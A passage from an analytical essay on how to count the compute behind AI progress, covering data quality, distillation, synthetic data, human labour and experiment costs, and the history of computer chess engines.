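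The unfiltered sample was the worst choice with a small compute budget, but it beat all five filtered versions when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Large models even learned something from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

The larger the sample, the more compute it takes before training on unfiltered text gives better results than training on filtered text. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from samples of up to 10 billion tokens and estimated that, for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, the unfiltered text would outperform one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and the archive is 24,000 times the size of their largest sample, so the date at which filtering stops helping is very uncertain. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to be important where compute is the bottleneck.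 Forethought cites the result as evidence that some improvements bring little or no gain at the frontier.

Dataset size has the opposite effect. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the usual 20 tokens per parameter requires about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. At 10²² FLOPs, the same rule requires about 180 billion, or 20 passes through OpenWebText. That repetition would put the 2019 dataset at a disadvantage that Patel and Han's budgets were too small to show. The 12-fold figure could overstate the gain for large models because it includes the benefit small models get from filtering, or understate it because it leaves out the benefit of having more text.

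A single factor may not describe the gain from data. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from over 2,000 models trained on 23 versions of web text. The versions differed in whether the text had been deduplicated, filtered or rewritten by a language model. These treatments changed the slope of the scaling curve as well as its height. The ranking of the datasets depended on the scale and on whether compute or the amount of text was fixed.

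*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* argues that people overrate data quality and underrate how developers use data. It examines a contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The contest holds the dataset constant, and the rate of improvement is still about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. Adding a rough allowance for data raises that to about 2.2-fold.

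The allowance comes from replications of GPT-2. One matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens, while the original reportedly used 100 billion. But the original run probably went through its text about ten times, and the replication used fresh text. The post estimates the gain from data quality alone at only 2- to 4-fold. On this view, part of the apparent data gain comes from choosing the right amount of text and avoiding repetition, which other studies count as improvements in method.

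### Why the findings in vision look different

Erdil and Besiroglu found that better methods in image recognition mainly saved compute rather than data. When the study's logarithmic rates are converted to yearly factors, new methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.7 a year (95% interval 1.3 to 8.6). For data, the factor was 1.5 (0.6 to 3.8). The interval for data includes 1, which would mean no improvement, and the two intervals overlap so much that the difference between compute and data is uncertain.

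This finding is compatible with Patel and Han's, because "data" means something different in each study. Erdil and Besiroglu measured data by the number of images and asked whether newer methods get more out of each one. Patel and Han changed the text itself. Because the vision study only counts images, the benefit of choosing better ones would appear there as an improvement in method.

### A student's compute with and without its teacher

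In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the compute this takes. With the usual rule of two FLOPs per parameter to process a token and six to train on it, the formula is approximately

compute = 6·N_S·D_S + a·2·N_T·D_S + b·6·N_T·D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for running the teacher on the student's text, and the third is for training the teacher. Setting a or b to 0 excludes that part of the teacher's compute, and setting it to 1 includes it.

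In a hypothetical case, a student model with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens. Its teacher has 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens.

| What the account includes | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| Student's training only | 0.6 × 10²¹ |
| Student's training and running the teacher | 2.0 × 10²¹ |
| Student's training and training the teacher | 6.5 × 10²¹ |
| All three | 7.9 × 10²¹ |

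The largest figure is 13 times the smallest, although the student is the same.

Busbridge and colleagues ran a large set of experiments, with models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, to find out when distillation saves compute. If the compute used to train the teacher is not counted, distillation beats ordinary training until the student's compute budget is large enough for ordinary training to catch up. If that compute is counted and the teacher is trained for a single student, ordinary training is always better.

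DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that Hugging Face distilled from BERT, is a well-known example of how easily these accounts go wrong. An article quoted by Epoch AI says that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, which Epoch AI describes as a thirty- to fortyfold reduction. But *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives no figure for BERT's training compute. It reports that DistilBERT took about 90 hours on 8 V100 graphics processors, or 720 processor-hours, and compares this with RoBERTa, a later model trained with more compute, which took a day on 1,024 V100s. DistilBERT's figure is 2.9% of RoBERTa's, so the 3% probably comes from this comparison.

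*BERT* (2018) gives the model's original training times, and *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) cites a BERT training run by Nvidia.

| Training run | Chip-hours | DistilBERT's 720 hours as a share |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 24,576 (V100) | 2.9% |
| BERT, Nvidia's run | 5,069 (V100) | 14% |
| BERT-large, original run | 6,144 (TPU) | 12% |
| BERT-base, original run | 1,536 (TPU) | 47% |

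The last two shares are rough because Google's TPU chips run at a different speed from V100s. Nvidia's run, which used the same type of chip as DistilBERT, suggests a sevenfold saving. Including the teacher's training brings the total to about 5,800 V100-hours, more than training BERT alone.

DistilBERT averaged 77.0 on a set of language tests, 97% of BERT-base's 79.5. If BERT-base's score were the performance threshold, DistilBERT's entry would be "not reached". DistilBERT also depended on BERT for its starting weights, which Sanh and colleagues took from every second layer of BERT. Starting from random weights instead lowered the average score by 3.7 points.

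### Reaching a level first and reaching it again

Distillation can reduce the compute needed to match an existing level of performance without showing that anyone could have first reached that level with so little compute. Suppose the best model took 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, and a developer then distils it into a student that matches its performance with 10²⁴. Any developer with access to the teacher can now reach this level with a tenth of the compute. But the student could not have been trained first, because its training data did not exist until someone had used 10²⁵ FLOPs to train the teacher.

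Epoch AI notes that distillation's dependence on a teacher model undermines the idea of effective compute. A tenfold compute-equivalent gain should let a developer with 10²⁵ FLOPs train a model as good as an ordinary one trained with 10²⁶. Distillation doesn't allow this if no teacher of that quality exists. The teacher's quality is not a strict limit, since Busbridge and colleagues found that students sometimes slightly outperform their teachers.

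Forecasters should therefore not use catch-up rates, such as those in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, to estimate how much compute the next level of capability will take. Leading models may also be distilled from other models. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI distilled o3 partly from GPT-4.5, in which case o3's own training compute would understate the compute it took to reach its level.

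### Text written by models

Developers also use models to write or rewrite training text, which is called synthetic data. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) counts the compute as

total = 6·N·D + 4·N_r·D·R

N is the size of the new model, D the number of tokens it trains on, N_r the size of the model that rewrites the text, and R the fraction of the text that it rewrites. The factor of 4 covers reading the original and writing a new version of the same length. If the rewriting model is as large as the new one and rewrites half the text, the total is a third more than the compute of training alone. If it is ten times as large and still rewrites half, the total is 4.3 times the compute of training alone. The formula leaves out the compute used to train the rewriting model.

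The extra compute for synthetic data can be moderate. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), producing the synthetic data took 26.7% of total compute for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion. The share fell because both models' data came from the same kind of small generator, with about 1 billion parameters. These figures include running the generator and training it further, but not its original pretraining.

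*It's All Training* (2026) reports about 6,100 GPU-hours for producing a fully synthetic dataset, or roughly 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs if the chips ran at a fifth of their peak speed. These figures exclude 81,264 requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote training examples for the smaller models that helped produce the dataset. Outsiders don't know how much compute these requests used, or how much of Gemini's training compute to add.

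### Sharing the compute among users

A teacher or dataset can serve many models, so an account needs a rule for dividing its compute. The main options are:

- charge each model the full amount
- divide the amount equally among all the models that use it
- divide it in proportion to use, such as the number of tokens the teacher processes for each model
- charge only the extra compute that each new model causes, such as running the teacher
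- charge nothing

Suppose the hypothetical student could reach the same loss without a teacher by training on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, which would take 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The next table divides the teacher's training compute equally among several such students and adds the compute used to run the teacher on each student's text.

| Students sharing the teacher | Share of teacher's training (FLOPs) | Total per student (FLOPs) | Gain over ordinary training |
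|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 0.4-fold |
| 6 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 3.0 × 10²¹ | about 1 |
| 10 | 0.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 1.2-fold |
| 100 | 0.06 × 10²¹ | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 1.5-fold |

If none of the teacher's compute is counted, the student needs a fifth as much compute as ordinary training. Counting the teacher's compute can raise the total to 2.6 times that of ordinary training.

Real projects have similar break-even points. *Learning from Contrasts* (2026) describes a small synthetic dataset that cuts the last stage of training from 192 GPU-hours to 10. Producing the dataset takes extra compute up front, which is recovered after two models. Since each model saves 182 GPU-hours, that extra compute must be at most about 364 GPU-hours. A developer who trained only one model would use more compute in total, but a comparison of training time alone would still show a 19-fold gain.

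Under equal division, the figure for a finished model falls whenever someone else uses the same dataset. *It's All Training* divides its dataset among four models, which comes to about 1,540 GPU-hours each if the shares are equal. A fifth model would lower that to about 1,230, so the account should state the number of users and the date. Dividing in proportion to use avoids counting users but requires records from the teacher's owner. If a teacher processes 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime and 100 billion of them are for one student, that student's share is 1%.

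The right rule depends on the question:

- To find out whether a developer could train a model today, charge only the extra compute, because the teacher already exists.
- To find out whether a paradigm could have reached a level from nothing, charge the full amount, including the training of any teacher.
- To add up the compute of a whole industry, use shares that sum to the total. Charging every student in full would count the same teacher many times.

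Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a distilled model's count includes the compute of the original model, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists synthetic data generation as also counting. This method suits a law that uses compute as a sign of what a model can do, since a small distilled model may have many of the original's abilities, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many chips the distilled model's developer needed.

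No account can follow the chain back indefinitely. A teacher model may have had its own teacher, and Mohri and colleagues expect the share of AI-generated text on the web to grow, so a model trained on recent web pages benefits from compute that nobody can trace. A workable boundary is to include models that the developer deliberately used to produce or select data, and to exclude whatever was already on the public web. Filtering Patel and Han's newer datasets also took some compute, which their count of training operations omits, but the amount per model is probably small because many models share the same public dataset.

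### Which data each method should get

Researchers should hold the data fixed when they want to isolate the effect of a method, as Gundlach and colleagues did when they trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text. A fixed dataset can still favour one method over another. In the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, small models did best with filtered text, while sufficiently trained large models did best with unfiltered text, so a method that works well at small sizes would look better on the filtered text. Repeating the comparison with a second, quite different dataset would show whether the choice of dataset affects the result.

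Each method should use its own data when measuring how much compute a complete system takes. Sometimes there is no alternative, because a hand-written search program has no training data and AlphaZero produces its own by playing against itself. A chess network trained on another engine's evaluations is more like a distilled student model, so its account should list the engine's compute separately.

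A comparison that spans several years should report both, ideally with all four combinations of old and new method and old and new data. In the example that opened this section, the old method needs 100 units with raw text and 20 with filtered text, and the new method needs 10 with filtered text. The new method's requirement with raw text is missing. If it is 50 units, the method gives a twofold gain with either kind of text. If it is 15, the gain is almost sevenfold with raw text but only twofold with filtered text, so a study that used only one kind of text would give a misleading figure for the other.

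## Counting human work and experiments

A FLOP count of the final training run omits the human work and earlier experiments behind an AI system. People supply part of the system's knowledge by writing rules, designing features (the measurements of a picture or text that a program works from), labeling examples, and writing the text that models learn from. Researchers also spend time and compute on ideas that fail and settings that work poorly.

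Measuring compute without counting the human work of writing rules favours hand-built systems. A program with hand-written rules may need almost no training compute, because its builders did the learning themselves. Replacing it with a learned system that does the same job then looks like a steep rise in requirements, although some of the new compute replaced human work. This kind of change was common. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites Rich Sutton's observation that AI researchers long tried to design their own knowledge into systems, while breakthroughs came more often from simple methods that could use more compute.

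Leaving out labels, text and trial runs has the opposite effect, because learned systems usually depend on them more.

Work that two methods share can't change which one needs less in total. All the networks in Hernandez and Brown's study learned from the same labelled pictures. If people spent ten seconds on each of the 1.28 million pictures, labelling took about 3,600 hours, or nearly two person-years of 2,000 hours. Adding those hours to both totals would shrink the 44-fold gain but not reverse it.

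### Rules and text in person-years

The best-known large hand-built system is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge as logical rules. The project is commonly said to have taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million over four decades, or $100,000 per person-year. These round totals cover everything the project did, including applications for customers. They are also not a requirement in the sense used so far, because nobody set a performance threshold for Cyc to reach.

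In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed a writing speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, a thousand words would cost $2.14, and a trillion words would cost $2.1 billion and take about 280,000 person-years.

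For every model, the estimated cost of the text was at least ten times the cost of training. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, and the latter is well above the range of 10 to 1,000 in the paper's abstract. For three of ten companies, the text would cost more than a year's revenue.

OpenWebText, the 9-billion-token dataset from the previous section, holds perhaps 7 billion words. By the same method, writing them would take about 1,900 person-years, roughly as much human work as went into Cyc, even though the dataset is small by current standards. Their costs differ widely, because those hours would cost about $15 million at Kandpal and Raffel's wage and $190 million at Cyc's.

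Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures. They assume that people write thirty words a minute, a typing speed that leaves no time for thought, and the real *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost about 400 times what their method gives. But some of their choices raise the estimate. They price every word in a dataset, including any written by a program. They also set out to value an equally useful dataset, but they price one of equal length. A developer who had to pay by the word would buy fewer words, and Kandpal and Raffel cite a finding that models can train on the same text four times with little loss.

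It is harder to decide whether to count the work of writing the training text at all. People wrote that text for other reasons, and it would exist without any language model. Kandpal and Raffel discuss the objection that a programmer who learns from a blog post and earns a promotion doesn't owe the blogger a share. They reject it as a guide to what companies should pay, but it has some force as a guide to what work to count, since nobody counts the writing of the textbooks that Cyc's rule-writers had read as part of the work of building Cyc.

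### What developers pay people now

Developers pay for some human work, mostly for the later stages of training. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a report by The Information that Mercor, which hires experts as contractors to write and grade training material, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. Of that revenue, about 91% came from companies that build foundation models, and about two-thirds went to the contractors.

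That is roughly $410 million in pay. At an average of $100 an hour, it would buy about 2,000 person-years, so one supplier may have used as much labour in six months as Cyc did in forty years. The average is a guess, and rates vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertised pay for attorneys at about a hundred times Kandpal and Raffel's wage.

Other suppliers are similar in size. SemiAnalysis puts Scale AI's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, and Epoch AI puts Surge AI's above $1 billion. A growing share of the spending goes on *training environments*, simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks and a program checks the result. Building them takes a lot of routine software engineering, such as copying existing websites. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments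 in the following year.

These sums are small compared with spending on compute. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a forecast of $500 million for one year's training data, about 1% of the $50 billion that, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to compute for 2026. Anthropic's $1 billion would be about 2.5% of its compute and infrastructure spending, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at close to $40 billion a year in late 2026. Both percentages are rough. Anthropic's $1 billion was a plan from a year earlier, and the OpenAI forecast may leave out environments, since Epoch AI puts both companies' data-related costs in the billions.

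Developers pay a few per cent as much for human data as for compute, but replacing the text they train on would cost many times as much as training. Nearly all of the difference is text that developers collect from the web for free.

The costs of labour and compute can be closer for a single training task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million. That comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 if developers reuse the task in five runs, which is enough to hire an attorney for six hours at $400 an hour. Mechanize sells such tasks and uses the figure to justify high prices for them. The token price also looks like what a customer would pay, and a developer running its own chips might pay much less.

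Salaries are harder to isolate. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's research and development spending at about $19 billion. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI's total compute budget in 2025 was about $17 billion, including the compute that served users. So at least $2 billion of the research and development spending, and probably much more, must have gone to other things, such as staff and data.

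### Experiments and failed runs

Most of the compute developers use for research does not go into the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Share of final runs | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
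| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they went public. For OpenAI, Epoch AI used press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. Assuming three years would lower the share of final runs from 9.6% to 8%, so the choice has little effect. The reports relied on documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, when the last quarter's figures were still projections.

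The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, most of the total for all of OpenAI's releases. For MiniMax, the estimate depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share drops to about 12%.

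All these ratios are based on dollars. The ratio in FLOPs is probably lower, because experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, owing to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's experiments used their chips half as fully, its total in FLOPs would be 5.7 times the final runs instead of 10. The totals also include synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models, so multiplying a particular model's training compute by ten does not give its development compute.

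Still, the ratios are large enough to affect other comparisons. Kandpal and Raffel compare the cost of training text with the cost of training runs. If the compute cost also included experiments at OpenAI's ratio, GPT-4's training text would cost about 30 times as much as the compute, instead of 300 times.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 by adding up the compute of every model trained in the paper that introduced it. Nine needed almost no FLOPs because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and need only a short test, though sometimes on many chips. For the rest, the compute grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), slower than the 5-fold yearly growth of the largest training runs. About half of the 36 would have been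 possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2.

Barnett's totals omit unpublished failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and the earlier research on which each invention builds, so they are a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. Barnett points out that they are not a lower bound on the compute required, because researchers with less compute might have managed with smaller experiments.

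Barnett's total for all the experiments in the Transformer paper is 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. That is 1.7 times the training compute of the larger model in the paper and 12 times that of the smaller one, by Hernandez and Brown's figures. It also equals the training compute of Seq2Seq, the recurrent translation system that the smaller Transformer matched with 61 times less compute. Counting the Transformer's experiments but not Seq2Seq's would therefore eliminate the gain, but it would compare one method's development with another's final training run. The comparison should include experiments for both methods or for neither.

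Hernandez and Brown count only final runs, which they say could make their 44-fold gain too high or too low. It is too high to the extent that it leaves out compute used to develop a network, such as the automated design search behind EfficientNet. It is too low to the extent that some inventions let a network train well under a wider range of settings, which reduces the number of trial runs needed.

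### Tuning one method harder than the other

Tuning one method more than another distorts a comparison between them, even if the compute totals exclude the tuning experiments. Results vary with each trial of new settings, and researchers keep the best one. More trials therefore tend to produce a better top result, even if the method itself is no better.

Suppose two teams test the same method under different names. The compute it needs varies with the settings and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of 2. One team tries a single setting, while the other tries 20 and reports the one that needs the least compute. The second team will typically report a requirement 3.7 times lower, or 5.7 times lower if it tries 100 settings. Readers would interpret this as a compute-equivalent gain of about 4 or 6, even though the methods are identical.

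Researchers usually know their own method better and have more reason to improve it, so comparisons tend to be biased towards the new method. This bias can be as large as the gains being measured. Smoothing the learning rate often changed Hernandez and Brown's results 2- to 4-fold, and most of the individual Transformer changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gained less than that.

Giving each method the same number of trials removes the bias in the example, but real methods differ in how many settings they have and how much is already known about them. Reporting each method's compute requirement after 1, 5, 20 and 100 trials would show whether the gain depends on tuning effort. The compute used for the trials should be reported alongside the requirement. Twenty full-size trials use about 20 times the compute of one run, and the settings they find reduce the requirement by a factor of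 3.7. The search is therefore worthwhile only for someone who will train the model many times or can run the trials at a small size.

### Putting labour and compute in one account

Adding person-years to FLOPs requires a common unit, and the usual choice is money. The conversion is

FLOPs per dollar = peak FLOPs per second × utilisation × 3,600 / price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu use a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. At that rate, Cyc's $200 million would buy about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, nearly a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

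In a hypothetical comparison, two systems reach the same performance threshold. The hand-built system took 250 person-years of work and 10²⁰ FLOPs, which cost about $200. The learned system took 25 person-years and 10²⁵ FLOPs, which cost $22.5 million. The learned system used 100,000 times as many FLOPs, but its total cost, including wages, is lower if a person-year costs more than about $100,000.

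| Cost of a person-year | Hand-built system | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $7.5 million | $23.3 million |
| $100,000 | $25.0 million | $25.0 million |
| $300,000 | $75.0 million | $30.0 million |

The break-even wage is the extra cost of compute divided by the extra labour, or $22.5 million / 225 = $100,000. It varies from about $54,000 to $250,000 over the ranges of utilisation (15% to 35%) and compute prices ($1.50 to $3 an hour) that Denain and Wu consider likely.

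The comparison also depends on the year. Barnett cites growth of about 1.3-fold a year in the compute a dollar buys. At the prices of ten years earlier, the same training would cost $310 million, and the hand-built system would be cheaper at any wage below $1.4 million. An analyst should therefore use the same year's prices for both systems and state the year. Adding up what each project spent at the time would make the later system look better merely because chips had become cheaper.

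If the cost of the training text is included, it far exceeds all the other costs. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs learns from about 5.8 trillion tokens, which would cost about $9 billion at Kandpal and Raffel's rate. The hand-built system would then be much cheaper at all three wages.

Another approach is to hold labour fixed and compare only compute. If each team gets 25 person-years, the hand-built system may never reach the threshold and would be recorded as "not reached". If each gets 250, the learned team might use the extra time to prepare better data and halve its compute, but the hand-built system would still need far less compute. So the ranking depends on the labour allowed, much as it depended on the wage. Fixing labour works best for comparing two learned methods in a new experiment, where equal teams and deadlines are practical. Labour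 can't be fixed afterwards for a system like Cyc.

Reporting person-years, final-run compute, experimental compute and paid data in separate columns avoids both problems. The columns rank two systems only if one is lower in every column, which will be rare when the systems come from different paradigms. But readers can apply their own wage, and can compare it with a break-even wage printed underneath to see whether their choice changes which system costs less. Anyone who must give a single figure should use money and state the year, the wage and what the figure leaves out.

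### Inventing a method and repeating it

The compute for experiments is mostly spent only once. If inventing a method takes I FLOPs and each later model takes R, the compute per model over n models is R + I/n. For a Transformer that matches Seq2Seq's performance, I is at least 4.0 × 10¹⁹ and R is about 6.6 × 10¹⁷. Relative to Seq2Seq's final run, compute per model falls by a factor of about 1 (almost no change) for a single model, 38 when 100 models share the experiments, and 60 when 10,000 do.

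Companies behind the frontier should benefit from this, since they can read publications, train on other models' outputs, or simply know that something is possible. Denain and Wu therefore expected final runs to make up a larger share of these companies' research compute. MiniMax fits the prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error margins, so they can't settle whether the prediction holds. A company that follows others in some areas may also still be exploring in others.

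Invention cost is the right figure for what it took to reach a level of performance for the first time. A forecaster who divides a developer's whole compute supply by the requirement of a final run leaves no compute for experiments. If final runs get a tenth of the supply and supply grows 5-fold a year, the forecast date is about 1.4 years too early. Repetition cost is better for estimating how soon competitors could follow, and a regulator may need both figures.

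The gap between the work of developing a system and the work of reproducing it is larger for some paradigms than for others. A competitor who reads the Transformer paper can skip most of the experiments behind it. Reading about Cyc explains how to write the rules, but a competitor without a copy of them would still have to repeat most of the 2,000 person-years of work. Counting only the work of reproduction therefore favours learned systems over hand-built ones, as long as the text that learned systems train on stays free.

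## Computer chess under each way of counting

Most of these choices can be tried on the history of computer chess. Chess has a common measure of strength, the Elo rating, and many old programs still run. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of about 64%, and 200 points means about 76%. Chess programs have gone through several paradigms, from handwritten knowledge to knowledge learned by a network.

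### Five systems

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched with 480 purpose-built chips. It averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of that match, according to Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2001). The chips scored each position on over 8,000 features, such as king safety and trapped pieces. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team decided the search was good enough and spent most of its time designing and tuning the scoring, with help from grandmasters.

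Deep Blue's compute is hard to state because its chips didn't run ordinary instructions. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions per position. At 200 million positions a second, that is 8 trillion instructions a second, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for a three-minute move. Fandom's *Deep Blue* gives a supercomputer rating of 11.38 billion floating-point operations a second, or about 2 × 10¹² per move. That rating almost certainly leaves out the chess chips, so Hsu's figure is better, but it is an upper limit. Campbell and colleagues explain that each extra feature slows down an ordinary program but did not slow down Deep Blue, so a software version would probably have had fewer features.

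Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, also relied on hand-written features. Like Deep Blue, it used *alpha-beta* search, which abandons a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. Its developers set the features' weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

AlphaZero replaced the features and the alpha-beta search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it only the rules (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, a search used both to choose moves, and the network learned from 44 million games the system played against itself. The same design also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained for one game can't play another well. People therefore designed AlphaZero once for all three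 games, but each game needed its own training compute.

Silver and colleagues don't give a FLOP count for AlphaZero's training, but their figures allow an estimate. AlphaZero played games against itself for nine hours on 5,000 of Google's TPU chips. Each move took 800 simulations and 40 milliseconds, so each chip ran 20,000 simulations per second, for a total of 3.2 × 10¹². The network had 27.6 million parameters, most of them applied to all 64 squares, so it needed about 3.5 × 10⁹ FLOPs per simulation, or about 1.1 × 10²² FLOPs for all of self-play. Adjusting the network took only about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so nearly all of the training compute went to search.

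Stockfish 12, released in 2020, adopted a small neural network for scoring positions and kept the engine's fast search. The network was trained on scores from an earlier version of Stockfish that used hand-written features, so it learned the human knowledge in those features indirectly.

The last system is a Transformer that plays without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these 15.3 billion evaluations. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the best. The exception is when its top five moves all have a predicted chance of winning above 99%. The program then plays Stockfish's choice, because otherwise the network sometimes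 plays aimlessly and fails to finish a won game.

Training ran for 10 million steps of 4,096 examples, each 79 tokens long. By the usual rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, training took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Scoring about 30 legal moves takes about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOPs.

All the compute figures in the table are estimates. They count one instruction as one FLOP, which is accurate enough for comparing systems that differ a hundredfold but not those that differ two- or threefold.

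| System | Training compute | Compute per move | Data | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Not reported | Up to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ in 3 minutes | Grandmaster games, for openings | Over 8,000 features, tuned with grandmasters |
| Stockfish 8 (2016) | Not reported | 1.2 × 10¹³ in 1 minute on 64 threads | Not reported | Hand-written features and search rules |
| AlphaZero (2017) | 1.1 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ in 1 minute on 4 TPUs | 44 million games against itself | Rules of chess and a general design |
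| Stockfish 16 (2023) | Not reported | 5 × 10⁹ to 1.5 × 10¹¹ in 1.5 seconds | Judgements of an earlier Stockfish | Search rules, and older features indirectly |
| Transformer (2024) | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 15.3 billion judgements by Stockfish 16 | Stockfish's, indirectly |

None of the papers gives person-years, so human work can't be added to the totals.

### Positions, operations and seconds

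Silver and colleagues stress that AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 while searching about a thousand times fewer positions, 80,000 a second against 70 million. The comparison is correct but is a poor measure of compute, because AlphaZero did far more arithmetic on each position. It used over a thousand times more operations per move. TPUs are very fast at such arithmetic, so both programs could still choose a move within a minute.

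The Transformer reverses the order again. On a TPU it chose a move in 57 milliseconds on average, while Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds to judge all the moves in a position. The Transformer was 27 times faster but used between 9 and 280 times more operations, depending on how many operations each Stockfish instruction performs. It was also about 400 Elo points weaker.

Dropping the search didn't save operations compared with AlphaZero either. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero scored 2,470 with 400 simulations per move, which takes about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs. The Transformer used nearly the same compute and scored 2,299. The network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, scored 2,292 by evaluating the position once. If its layers have the usual form, that takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, some 60 times less than the Transformer. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that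 Leela's developers were aiming for strong play with little compute, while they wanted to find out whether a network could learn to approximate a search program.

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Daniel Monroe and the Leela team adapted the Transformer to chess and optimised it for playing strength instead of imitating a search engine. Ruoss and colleagues report that the adapted networks outperform theirs at similar sizes and with fewer FLOPs. Searchless Transformers therefore need less compute than their own 2024 experiment suggests.

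Using Stockfish as the Transformer's teacher adds little compute. Producing its judgements took 8,864 days of processor time. At 3 billion instructions a second, that is about 2 × 10¹⁸ instructions, less than a thousandth of the training compute. Even at 100 billion operations a second, it would be 1.5%. The compute and human work that went into making Stockfish a good teacher can't be counted.

### Christiano's two-way test

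In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to separate better software from bigger computers, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. Take an old and a new engine, each among the best of its time, and play two matches:

- Run the old engine on the hardware of its day, and find how little compute the new engine needs to match it.
- Run the new engine on modern hardware, and find how much compute the old engine needs to match it.

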